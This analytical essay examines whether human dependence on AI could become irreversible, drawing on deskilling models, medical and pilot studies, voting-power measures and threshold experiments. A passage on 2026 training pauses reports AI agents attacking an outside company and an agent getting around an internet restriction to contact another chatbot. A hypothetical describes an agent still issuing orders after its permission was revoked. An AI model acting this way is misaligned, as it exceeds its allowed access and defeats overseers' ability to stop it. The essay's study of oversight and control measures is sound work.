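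A different problem with K, the measure of AI capability, is that it is already close to its maximum. Park and colleagues divide an AI model's score on each of four exams by that of human experts, cap each ratio at 1 and average the four. The exams cover general knowledge, short programming tasks, medicine and law. K was 0.86 for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 0.96 for GPT-4.1 in April 2025. It can have risen by at most another 0.04 since then, although METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete show very large gains.

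High exam scores don't mean that AI can do the corresponding job. Park and colleagues acknowledge this and call their values of K upper bounds. But if K for real work is well below the exam scores, nobody knows whether AI is near the threshold of 0.85 yet. If the scores are right, AI passed the threshold years ago, and the paper offers no evidence that professional skills have collapsed as the simulations predict. A dispute over how to rank GPT-4's bar exam result is enough to move its average from 0.86 to 0.83, so whether the threshold would have given a warning depends on one test.

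Huang and Vishnoi make no such forecast. They describe their model as a way to understand qualitative behaviour, and they use invented data to illustrate how to estimate its parameters. The studies they cite found that AI improved people's immediate results but left them with weaker skills. These findings are equally consistent with their model and with simple forgetting and a single stable state.

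A better test would compare learners who use the same AI and have similar skill but start with different habits of delegation. If there is a basin boundary, the learners should separate into two groups, one increasingly independent and the other increasingly dependent. If there is only forgetting, later giving everyone the same rules on AI use should bring the learners together again. The model predicts that they will separate, so a long enough experiment could refute it.

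Huang and Vishnoi also varied their assumptions, including by modeling AI that is good at some tasks and poor at others, learners who misjudge the AI, and learners with more than one skill. They found two outcomes in every version, which makes the result less likely to depend on one convenient formula, although most of these checks are simulations. In one version, the bad outcome is milder because people learn something by studying the AI's answers. If they learn from those answers as strongly as they forget, skill settles at half the AI's level instead of at zero.

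### Government as the learner

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) applies similar reasoning to governments that rely on AI as capable as people. Public attention goes to visible crises, so governments hand more decisions to fast AI systems and neglect the experts who work on slow problems. Governments then become less able to challenge AI decisions, which leads them to delegate even more. In the paper's simulation, this capacity falls below the point where it can recover after about 18 years. Formal procedures for contesting AI decisions and similar safeguards delay this to about 25 years, and protected budgets for long-term work delay it to about 38.

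These dates depend on the assumptions that full delegation removes 8% of capacity a year and that disuse removes another 9%. Sahoo takes these rates from studies of other subjects, such as outsourcing in manufacturing. One source for the disuse rate is the paper *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*. The printed equation for capacity also has no growth term, so capacity can only fall or stay the same. The simulation therefore assumes irreversibility and provides no evidence for it.

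Another objection is that these models start with healthy institutions and a public that reasons well, and treat decline as a result of relying on AI, when it may have started earlier. According to the US National Center for Education Statistics, the share of American adults at the lowest levels of literacy rose from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023, and for most of that period the public did not have access to capable chatbots. Literacy is only a rough guide to how well a society makes decisions. But if the objection is right, people were already closer to the basin boundary than the models assume when they began relying on AI, and less delegation would be enough to push them across. It would also be harder to tell whether AI caused a fall in test scores.

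### The case that skills shift

Optimists doubt that losing particular skills makes people less capable overall. When a machine takes over one task, people can spend the time on another. An accountant who no longer adds up columns can learn to advise clients, and may know more in total. Pocket calculators were better than people at arithmetic and spread almost everywhere, but no general collapse of human ability followed.

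Park and colleagues regard the possibility that people will spend the time AI saves them on other skills as the strongest argument against them. They test it in a model where people divide their time between two skills. If AI takes over the first skill and people spend all the time they save on the second, their total capability ends up slightly higher than before. If AI becomes good at both, both human skills collapse, however people divide their time. The gain exists only while AI is strong at one skill and weak at the other, so in this model reallocating time delays the loss but doesn't prevent it.

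A model with two skills may understate the optimists' case because it leaves out new skills. When people left farming, much of the work their grandchildren would do did not yet exist. But new tasks help only if people learn them faster than AI does, which is doubtful if AI becomes as broadly capable as Kulveit and colleagues fear.

Park and colleagues argue that calculators did no harm because their scope is narrow. They estimate that arithmetic makes up 1% of people's mental tasks and that AI will cover 80% in 2030. The distinction is sensible, but they chose the calculator figure already knowing the outcome, and they describe all such figures as rough. The calculator's harmlessness is therefore only weak support for their model, though it isn't evidence against it.

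Optimists can also object that these models leave little room for people and AI to do better together. In Huang and Vishnoi's basic equations, the quality of a delegated task depends only on the AI, so a skilled user gets no more out of it than an unskilled one. In Di Santi and Florida's simulation, people with AI outperformed the better of the two working alone only after the researchers added a term that let human skill improve the joint result. Without that term they never did, even when people lost no skill. If human skill improves joint results in real work too, people have a reason to keep their skills that the basic models ignore. Huang and Vishnoi still found two outcomes when they made the AI's results depend partly on the user's skill, so this benefit weakens the feedback but may not remove it.

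Whether people can reverse their reliance on AI depends on which skills they keep, not on their total capability. Suppose the engineers at a power company stop balancing the grid by hand and become excellent at planning new lines. They may be more skilled than ever, as optimists would expect, but if the company has to switch off its AI, it needs people who can balance the grid that night. Losing a skill does no harm to human control if nobody would need that skill to check the AI, overrule it or take over from it. For example, few people can work out a square root on paper, but this has not reduced human control over calculators because their answers are easy to check.

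## Measuring whether reversal is still possible

A power company that uses AI to balance its grid can test whether its engineers could still do it by hand. It can switch the AI off for a night, with a backup ready. Such a test directly measures the ability to reverse, without assuming that a threshold exists. It can also show that going back is getting harder even when recovery from small shocks is as fast as ever.

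Reversal requires someone with the authority to decide that people will take a task back, and people who are able to do it.

### Who can still decide

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) of RAND, an American nonprofit research organisation, propose a way to measure authority. Their model draws on *social choice theory*, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. A *decisive coalition* is a group that gets its way whenever its members agree, whatever everyone else wants. It is *minimal* if losing any one member would stop it being decisive. In a committee of five that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten such coalitions.

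Moon and Boudreaux suggest tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them. In their model, AI can erode human agency in three ways: human disenfranchisement, which removes people from decisions; AI enfranchisement, which gives AI systems decision-making power; and agenda control, in which AI shapes which options reach the people who decide.

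As an illustration, suppose a committee of five people gives votes to AI systems one at a time and continues to decide by majority.

| AI votes | Votes needed to win | Minimal decisive coalitions | Of these, all human | Of these, all AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 35 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 56 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 126 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 6 | 210 | 0 | 0 |
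| 6 | 6 | 462 | 0 | 1 |

With four AI votes, the five people can still abolish those votes, but only if they all agree. With five AI votes, they need the support of at least one AI system, although together they can still block a proposal. With six, they can no longer block one. Removing a person has a similar effect to adding an AI vote. If one of the five people leaves while there are four AI votes, the remaining four can no longer win alone.

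Unlike in a sorites series, the voting rules here set a definite step at which the people lose the power to reverse. If a simple majority can change the membership, that step is the fifth AI vote. If changing the membership takes two thirds of the votes, it is the third. It is also the third under majority rule if one of the five people always sides with the AI systems. Under majority rule, the makeup of the smallest winning coalitions gives some warning, because the share made up only of people falls from 100% to 33% with the first AI vote and to under 1% with the fourth.

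The model also has an end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. Moon and Boudreaux suggest using it as a reference point for monitoring how far a group is from irreversibility. But the number of coalitions can be misleading. In the table, it rises from 10 to 462, away from one, while people lose their power. A council that requires unanimity has only one minimal coalition, the full council, even if every member is human. So the composition of the coalitions matters more than their number, and the last chance to reverse may come well before the end state.

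### What the votes leave out

The table treats each AI system as an independent voter. Four copies of the same model would probably vote alike, and they would then need only one person to join them for a majority of the nine votes. The four AI systems could never win alone, but the people could outvote them only if all five agreed.

Counting votes also fails to detect agenda control. If an AI system reduces 100 bids for a contract to a shortlist of three and the five people choose among those, all ten minimal coalitions are still entirely human. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Benjamin Boudreaux calls this the most subtle of the three routes, because people never learn about the options that AI has excluded. An organisation could look for agenda control by taking a random sample of cases and asking staff to draw up their own shortlist from all the bids in each.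 If a staff shortlist differs from the AI's, the organisation can examine whether the AI left out good options.

Boudreaux also suggests watching how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide and how many tasks an AI system has authority over. The override rate is the easiest to misread. Suppose officials review 1,000 recommendations a month, of which 100 are wrong, and they correct 80. A year later they correct only 16. The AI may now make just 20 mistakes, of which the officials still catch 80%, or it may still make 100 and the officials have mostly stopped checking. Planting known errors among the recommendations would help distinguish the two cases, as long as the officials could not tell which errors were planted.

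Even people who check carefully may be unable to act on what they find. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Its example is a farmer who can't cook and stays hungry despite a great harvest. Similarly, a board that votes unanimously to take payroll back from AI has set a goal it can't achieve if it employs nobody who can run payroll.

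On this definition, control requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, with enough capacity to deal with obstacles. Votes mainly cover the deciding step. Chin and colleagues add that control is relative to who holds it and at what level, so anyone measuring it has to specify both. For example, a hospital's managers might keep control of its budget while its doctors lose control of diagnosis.

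RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making. Moon and Boudreaux also advise organisations to assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which would require keeping the necessary expertise and institutional knowledge. An audit that checked only who has the authority to decide would not detect the loss of that expertise and knowledge.

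### Doctors working without AI

Some of the most direct evidence on ability comes from colonoscopy. Doctors called endoscopists search the bowel for polyps, growths that include adenomas, which can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspected polyps on screen during the examination.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the AI was on. The team compared examinations done without AI in the three months or so before the introduction with examinations done without it in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

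Before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, the rate was 145 of 648 (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which should lower the rate, and more of them were men, which should raise it. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. But the reasons for the examinations also differed, and in more than a third of cases the reason was unknown. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that seasonal variation or a general trend could explain the fall. Its search found no other study with direct evidence on skill loss.

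The fall may also have mattered less for patients than its size suggests. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination was 0.062 before and 0.063 after, so the missed growths may have been mostly less advanced ones, though these numbers are too small to confirm this.

The endoscopists in this study still used AI on some days and worked without it on others. Park and colleagues, who used the result to set the forgetting rate in their model, instead describe it as a decline after AI was removed. The endoscopists may have kept their skill but become less attentive on the days without AI, perhaps because they had grown used to waiting for a mark on the screen.

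In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm across 5,013 colonoscopies. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
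|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. The less experienced group appears to have kept part of its gain mostly because of who did the examinations. Three of the seven performed only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies in the last phase, so colleagues with higher rates counted for more. Allowing for differences between endoscopists removes almost all of this remaining gain.

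A drop as large as the Polish one would probably have shown up in the experienced group. An 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% requires roughly 820 examinations in each period, and this group performed over 1,000 in each. The group's result is compatible with a fall of up to about five percentage points. The less experienced group performed only 476 examinations after the removal, and its members were still gaining experience, which could have hidden a loss.

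The two results do not necessarily conflict. The experienced Norwegian endoscopists found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it. The last phase also took months, so a loss that lasted only a few weeks would have had little effect on the average. In that case, the decline in the Polish study was real but temporary. The two studies also used different AI systems and counted different growths. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a third study of AI-assisted colonoscopy, calls that study's result reassuring. The evidence is too weak to say that endoscopists lose skill by using AI, let alone that they lose it permanently.

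Recovery tests can also do harm. Budzyń and colleagues cite a combined analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If this applied everywhere, doctors examining 1,000 patients without AI would find adenomas in about 81 fewer of them. Some more recent studies of everyday practice suggest that the benefit is smaller. But the better AI becomes, the more harm a test without it does, so hospitals have less reason to run such tests just as their reliance on AI is growing.

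### Students and pilots

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports a randomised experiment with nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey. In four 90-minute sessions, students practised mathematics with a standard GPT-4 chatbot, with a tutoring version that gave hints instead of answers, or without AI. They then took an exam without help. Students with the standard chatbot did 48% better than the control group in practice but 17% worse in the exam. The tutoring version largely removed the disadvantage in the exam.

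Random assignment makes this stronger evidence of cause than the Polish comparison. But students took the exam right after practising, in the same session, so it measured how much they had gained from the practice. It doesn't show that they lost skills they already had, or that the gap lasted. Park and colleagues write of "persistent deficits" among the students who delegated completely, but such exams can't establish that the deficits persisted. The result is still relevant to reversal, because a society needs newly trained people as well as experienced ones, and poor training will reduce the number of capable staff only years later.

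The best-known study of pilots, *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014), tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different levels of automation. The pilots had mostly kept their ability to control the aircraft by hand, even those who reported little practice. They had more trouble with the mental tasks of manual flying, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or noticing a failed instrument.

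Park and colleagues reported that 38% to 44% of pilots failed basic tests of situational awareness. That would be six or seven of the 16 pilots, and a result of six is compatible with a true rate from about 15% to 65%. The pilots had not taken the same tests before their years with autopilot, and Park and colleagues assume that nearly all of them would once have passed. The study also did not measure how quickly a refresher course would restore the lost abilities.

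The mixed result matters more than the percentage for designing a recovery test. An airline that tested only whether its pilots could hold a course by hand would have concluded that they could do without automation. A useful test has to cover the whole job, including mental tasks and rare faults.

### From a test of skill to a date

Evaluators can combine a finding about ability with staff numbers to estimate when reversal will fail. Suppose 150 people process an agency's cases before AI takes over. Two of these trained people then leave each month, and nobody replaces them. If the agency needs to go back, it can train five people a month, and it has set a limit of 12 months for the return.

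The agency can add 60 people in a year, so it needs at least 90 who still know the work. The number who do will fall to 90 30 months after the handover. If nothing else changes, month 30 is the point of no return, and managers can calculate this on the first day.

The date depends on the assumptions. If experienced trainers are among the first to leave and the agency can train only three people a month, the last chance to reverse comes in month 18. If the agency takes on a third more cases because AI has made them cheap to process, it would need 200 people, and the last chance comes in month 5. An agency may pass the point of no return without losing many staff, because AI lets its workload grow beyond what its people could ever handle.

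In this example, a short test could also mislead. In month 24, the agency still has 102 trained people. If they worked 50% longer for a week, they could do the work of 153, and a one-week test without AI would succeed. Yet if the agency can train only three people a month, its last chance to reverse passed six months earlier. A staff count can mislead too, because it can include people who are qualified but out of practice, so the count and the test work best together.

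Unlike an early-warning signal, this calculation needs no long record and gives a lead time in months. It works for an agency whose tasks and staff are easy to count. An estimate for a whole country would have to add up thousands of these calculations and account for everyone seeking the same trainers at once.

### The training pauses of 2026

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused parts of their work after their AI agents got into outside systems. These pauses are partial evidence that reversal is still possible, because the companies stopped work they had strong commercial reasons to continue.

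OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, on 11–13 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for models it meant to release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) adds that its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. Six days later, the company began releasing a new model, GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) says that Anthropic halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

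OpenAI paused a second time in September. The Press Trust of India reported that month that an agent in a training run had got around a restriction on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. According to the Associated Press, it will resume training only when it is confident that it has additional safeguards. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reports up to early October do not mention a restart.

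So two leading developers were able to stop, at least for weeks. This counts against the view that competition has already made any halt impossible. But pausing training is very different from withdrawing AI that a society depends on. When a training run stops, hospitals and banks can keep using their existing models and don't have to find staff to replace them. The August pause was also short, and the work then went ahead. The open-ended pause in September will be better evidence if it lasts while rivals continue.

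The delays may be more informative than the pauses. OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to establish that its own agents were probably behind it. *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion article about defence in Eurasia Review, describes a faster response by the UK's AI Security Institute. On 28 July, after detecting unusual data transfers during a cybersecurity evaluation, the institute ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour.

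The article proposes measuring how long it takes to revoke an AI system's authority across a whole deployment and reach a safe way of working. An average isn't enough, because an occasional long delay could be the one that matters. The measurement also needs independent records. In the article's hypothetical example, a military operator withdraws an AI system's permission to redirect shipments and sees a confirmation on the screen, but a second agent keeps issuing orders through another service. The article also recommends that operators practise essential functions without AI, because the time needed to stop an AI system doesn't show whether people could do its work afterwards.

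### Delegation figures and chatbot conversations

Recovery tests are expensive, so it would help if figures that companies already collect could replace them. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work. Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings.

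This figure measures how much work the company delegates, which is closer to a cause of lost reversibility than to a measure of it. Two companies could both report 26% even if researchers at one could take the work back tomorrow and would only work more slowly, while those at the other no longer understand the experiments well enough to continue them. To tell the two apart, Anthropic could give staff a random sample of the tasks that Claude led, have them work without AI, and record how many tasks they finish and how long they take.

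The speed of the rise in delegation could still help an organisation decide how often to run a recovery test, though it can't replace the test. If delegation can grow from almost nothing to a quarter of the work in six months, an annual test could miss most of the change.

Conversations with chatbots provide another indirect indicator. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma et al., 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for exchanges that could distort a person's view of reality, replace their value judgements or lead them to act against their values. Severe cases made up fewer than one in 1,000 conversations but were more common on personal subjects such as relationships. The share of conversations with this potential grew over the period. Users also rated these conversations more highly, so a company that relied on user satisfaction would get no warning and might make the problem worse.

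The study measures potential harm from the text of conversations, so it can't show what people did afterwards or whether they could have decided well without help. The increase might partly reflect a change in who uses the chatbot and for what. The conversations are mostly private, so their link to institutions is indirect. A minister who asks a chatbot about every decision matters more to human control than thousands of people who ask it how to word a message, but a count of conversations weights them all equally.

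### Candidate measures

These measures detect different failures, and none of them covers both authority and ability.

| Measure | What it detects | How early | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who belongs to the minimal decisive coalitions | loss of formal authority | before people lose their majority, if the rules are written down | misses shortlists, habitual approval and AI systems that vote alike |
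| Share of planted errors that reviewers catch | reviewers who no longer check | while they still have the power to overrule AI | planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones |
| Performance without AI, compared with an earlier baseline | loss of skill | only after the loss has begun | overtime, changes in the cases and tests of only part of the job |
| Estimated time to restore human work | too few trained people or trainers | months or years ahead | staff may be out of practice, and the workload may grow |
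| Time to revoke an AI system's authority | inability to stop it | whenever someone runs a realistic drill | reveals nothing about coping afterwards |
| Share of work that AI leads | growing delegation | early | a high share may be easy to reverse, and a low one may include the tasks that matter most |
| Disempowering patterns in conversations | people giving up their own judgement | possibly early | measures potential harm to individuals, not the state of institutions |

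## Where to stop when the threshold is unknown

A government can measure how much authority and skill its people have left and still not know how many more tasks it can safely hand to AI. It then needs a rule for when to stop, and such rules are hard to follow because one more task nearly always looks worth handing over.

### The self-torturer

The philosopher Warren Quinn (1990) described this difficulty in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*. A man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial runs from 0 (off) to 1,000. Each week he may leave the dial alone or turn it up by one setting for $10,000, but he may never turn it down. Neighbouring settings feel the same to him, so each turn seems to earn him $10,000 for no extra pain. But at 1,000 he would have $10 million and be in so much pain that he would gladly give back all the money to return to 0.

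Quinn argues that the man should choose a reasonable stopping point before he starts and keep to it. Suppose he chooses 300. When he gets there, 301 will look better, but he knew it would when he made the plan. White (2015) reports in *The Problem of Self-Torture* that Quinn thought a reasonable plan "still binds" if the man correctly anticipated all the facts, including his later preferences. Only new information would justify changing it.

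Tenenbaum and Raffman (2012), in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, doubt that the plan matters so much. Suppose the man plans to stop at 25 but goes on to 26 and stops there. He is richer than he was at 25 and feels no different, so it is hard to say what he did wrong. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued that a man who abandons his plan should expect to continue to 1,000 and regret it. Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that a rational man would expect to stop earlier, because 1,000 is plainly unacceptable.

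"Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer" discusses a man who is paid each time he turns up a dial that permanently increases his pain by an amount too small to notice. The paper compares a life without much pain to writing a book. An author can take any particular afternoon off and still finish the book, but can't take every afternoon off. Similarly, no single turn of the dial is irrational, but turning it 1,000 times is. Because the man must stop somewhere acceptable, he may refuse the money at some point even though one more turn, considered alone, would leave him better off. The paper does not identify the setting at which he should refuse.

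White points out that Quinn's answer doesn't cover a man who never makes a plan and ends up at 1,000. He has not broken a plan, yet he has clearly gone wrong. White would judge him by the plans he could reasonably have adopted, whether or not he adopted one. By this standard, a government that never set a limit on delegation can still be criticized for passing every limit it could sensibly have set.

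### Whether some step must make a difference

The obvious objection is that the harm must come from individual turns. The man would give back $10 million to undo 1,000 turns. If the harms of the separate turns add up to the harm of the whole series, the average turn does more than $10,000 of damage, so at least one turn was a bad bargain.

Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy, whose argument Tenenbaum and Raffman discuss, explain how two settings could differ without the man noticing. In their example, he tries the settings many times in different orders and describes each one. He might call one setting "slightly painful" 96.3% of the time and the next one up "slightly painful" 96% of the time, and call them "moderately painful" on the remaining trials. No single trial reveals a difference, but the record gives him reason to expect more pain at the higher setting.

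Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that he may care only about how he feels now. They also imagine a man with mild back pain who can earn $100,000 by accepting one injection that makes the pain imperceptibly worse. Nearly everyone would tell him to accept, however bad his back already is. But if one step in the series is a bad bargain, a man whose pain is already at that step should refuse the injection, even if it is the only one he is offered.

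Other philosophers reject their account. Elson's *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites* (2016) argues that the puzzle doesn't justify their revision of the standard theory of rational choice. The blog post *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016) argues that the man's interest in avoiding pain is a matter of degree and has no vague finishing line.

For AI, the objection is largely right if there is a hidden boundary, because a step can then carry an expected loss that nobody notices. If the boundary is equally likely to lie at any of the next 300 tasks, handing over the next task has a 1 in 300 chance of crossing it. A society that values losing reversibility at $30 billion should therefore count $100 million against handing over that task, even if nothing seems to change.

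Tenenbaum and Raffman describe a harder case, in which every cigarette carries the same small chance of starting a cancer. If one cigarette is worth the risk, the next one is too, so a smoker who weighs each one separately will smoke either always or never. To smoke a few and then quit, the smoker has to consider the total risk. Similarly, suppose each new use of AI has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an irreversible loss, and a country accepts a total risk of 10%. It can then allow 105 uses. The 106th would be no more dangerous than the first, but it would push the total risk above 10%.

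### Many people at the dial

Quinn's self-torturer receives both the money and the pain, and nobody else can turn his dial. A company that hands tasks to AI keeps the profit but shares the harm with everyone. If it follows Quinn's advice and stops at a sensible point, its rivals can continue, so a plan works only if it binds all of them. Tenenbaum and Raffman's main point still applies, because a pattern of steps can be disastrous even if each company's step looks reasonable. But being entitled to stop is little help to a company that loses its customers by stopping.

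Suppose ten companies can each gain $1 million from one more step, and each would lose $100 million if any of them crossed the boundary. If the boundary is equally likely to be anywhere in the next 500 steps, a step costs the company that takes it $0.2 million in expected losses and costs all ten together $2 million. A company acting in its own interest takes the step, although the group would be better off if it didn't. It would have reason to stop only if the range shrank below 100 steps.

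The self-torturer also has a period each week when he can try any setting and then go back, so he knows what setting 1,000 feels like. A society can't briefly try complete reliance on AI in the same way. But it can undo its early steps if it acts before the point of no return, whereas he can never permanently turn the dial down.

### Experiments with an uncertain threshold

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested how people behave in such a situation. They put 400 German students into groups of ten and gave each student €11 to spend on chips for the group. A student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid each member of the group €0.05, but if the group bought too few, each member lost €15 from a separate fund of €20. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged how many chips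 they would buy, but neither was binding.

Cooperation collapsed when the students didn't know where the threshold was, but not when they were unsure only about the size of the loss. When groups needed exactly 150 chips, eight of ten succeeded. All ten succeeded when they knew the threshold but the loss could be anywhere from €10 to €20. But when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, the average group bought only 77. Nine of the ten groups were certain to suffer the loss, and the tenth had a 93% chance of it.

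If the threshold is known to be 150 and the other nine students buy 15 chips each, a student who buys 14 saves €1 and loses €15. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, each extra chip in that range lowers the chance of the loss by one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, and every chip also pays each student €0.05. A chip that costs €1 is therefore worth only €0.20 to its buyer, although it is worth €2 to the ten students together.

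For a range of R chips, the last expensive chip is worth buying for selfish reasons only if

15/R + 0.05 > 1

which means that R must be below about 15.8. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this prediction with 500 students in the same game.

| Possible thresholds | Groups certain to avoid the loss, out of 10 | Students who bought at least as many chips as they pledged |
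|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 | 18% |

In the second row, the other six groups still had at least a 30% chance of escaping. In the third row, no group escaped, though the range was only ten chips wider. Cooperation collapsed where the theory predicted. The results in the first and last rows match those in the 2012 paper, so they probably come from the same groups and do not confirm the earlier result independently.

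The dividing line depends on the stakes. If each student stood to lose €50 instead of €15, the line would move from about 16 chips to about 53. Companies that expected to suffer greatly from a loss of human control might therefore cooperate under much more uncertainty than these students did, but only if they believed that their own restraint would make a difference.

### A vague warning halfway through

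Uncertainty never changed in these games, but a real warning would arrive after years of uncertainty, when people had already formed habits. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2024) tested the effect of a late warning in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals, and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, with 240 people at an Australian university, in groups of six. Each player had $40 and could contribute $0, $2 or $4 in each of ten rounds. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, everyone lost 90% of their remaining money. Some groups unexpectedly received better information before round 6.

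| What groups knew about the threshold | Average group total | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|
| $120 from the start | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 42% |
| $0 to $240, then $84 to $156 | $109 | 38% |
| $0 to $240, then $108 to $132 | $124 | 61% |

The vaguer warning had no clear effect. The precise one raised contributions in the second half of the game, but the improvement from 42% to 61% was not statistically significant because there were only ten groups in each row. Even with the precise warning, only two groups in ten reached $132, the total that would have made them completely safe. An equal share of $132 was $22 a player, only $2 more than an equal share of $120.

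A warning that people will lose the ability to reverse course "some time in the next 30 years" could therefore be true and still have little effect on competing companies. It is much more useful to a government that can set rules for all of them, because the government can count the whole expected loss. In the students' game, someone who owned all ten accounts would have bought 200 chips and been safe, without knowing any more than the students did.

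More research may not make the warning precise enough. According to Climate Central, a climate news organisation, Barrett said uncertainty about climate thresholds can never fall to near zero. He and Dannenberg recommend penalties that do not depend on the threshold. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, restricts trade with countries that stay outside it, so those countries lose some trade at once. For AI, governments could refuse to buy from companies that exceed an agreed limit on delegation.

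The participants were students and university staff playing for small sums, and real governments have more time to negotiate and build trust. Uncertainty also did less damage in the ten-round game than in the single-round game. Groups without a warning had a 42% chance of success over ten rounds, but almost none in a single round. Hurlstone and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people contributed more when the threshold was uncertain than when there was no threshold, so a vague warning may be better than none.

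### What an unreliable alarm is worth

An alarm can also be wrong about whether there is any danger. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a country is approaching a point of no return, and its alarm goes off in 80% of cases where one is near and 20% of cases where none is. Out of 1,000 such countries, 50 would be in danger and 40 of those would get an alarm, but so would 190 of the other 950. An alarm would therefore be right in 40 cases out of 230, or about 17%.

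After an alarm, a measure that would avert the loss is worth taking on average if it costs less than 17% of that loss. If the measure would work only half the time, the limit is about 9%. Without an alarm, the probability of danger falls to 1.3%. The alarm therefore changes the decision about a fully effective measure only if it costs between 1.3% and 17% of the loss, because a cheaper one is worth taking anyway and a more expensive one is not worth taking even after an alarm.

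All these figures depend on the *prior*, the probability of danger before anyone looks at the alarm.

| Prior | Probability after an alarm | Probability if the alarm stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 17% | 1.3% |
| 20% | 50% | 6% |
| 50% | 80% | 20% |

Two officials could agree on how good the alarm is and still disagree by a factor of 20 about how much to spend when it goes off. For human control over AI, past cases can't settle this disagreement because there are none. The size of the loss is also disputed. An official who thinks keeping human control is worth any amount of money would act with or without an alarm, so the alarm wouldn't affect that official's decision.

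The assumed error rates may also be too generous. This alarm goes off four times as often when the danger is real as when it isn't, so a warning multiplies the odds of danger by four. On the monthly lake data, a warning from the unscaled version of the neural network EWSNet multiplied the odds by only 1.15, which would raise a prior of 5% to less than 6%.

A second alarm of the same quality would raise the probability from 17% to 46% if its errors were independent of the first one's. Two indicators calculated from the same employment records would not meet that condition. Checking an alarm repeatedly also makes a false alarm more likely. With a false alarm rate of 20% a year, a country that is safe for ten years has an 89% chance of at least one false alarm, and officials may have stopped responding to them by the third.

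### Whether there is time to respond

A correct alarm can still come too late. If a reversal has to be complete by a certain date, the point of no return comes before that date by as long as the reversal takes. The alarm must come earlier still, so that people have time to confirm it and decide what to do.

The reversal also takes longer as dependence deepens. Suppose an agency gets a warning 36 months before the final date. It needs 12 months to confirm the warning and 6 to decide, and at the current level of dependence the reversal would take another 12, for a total of 30. But the agency keeps handing over tasks while it confirms and decides, and every two months of this add one month to the reversal. After 18 months, the reversal takes 21 months instead of 12, so the agency finishes after 39 months, three months too late.

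If w is the number of months it spends confirming and deciding, the agency succeeds only if

w + 12 + w/2 ≤ 36

so w can be at most 16 months. An official who ignored the growing dependence would think there were 24.

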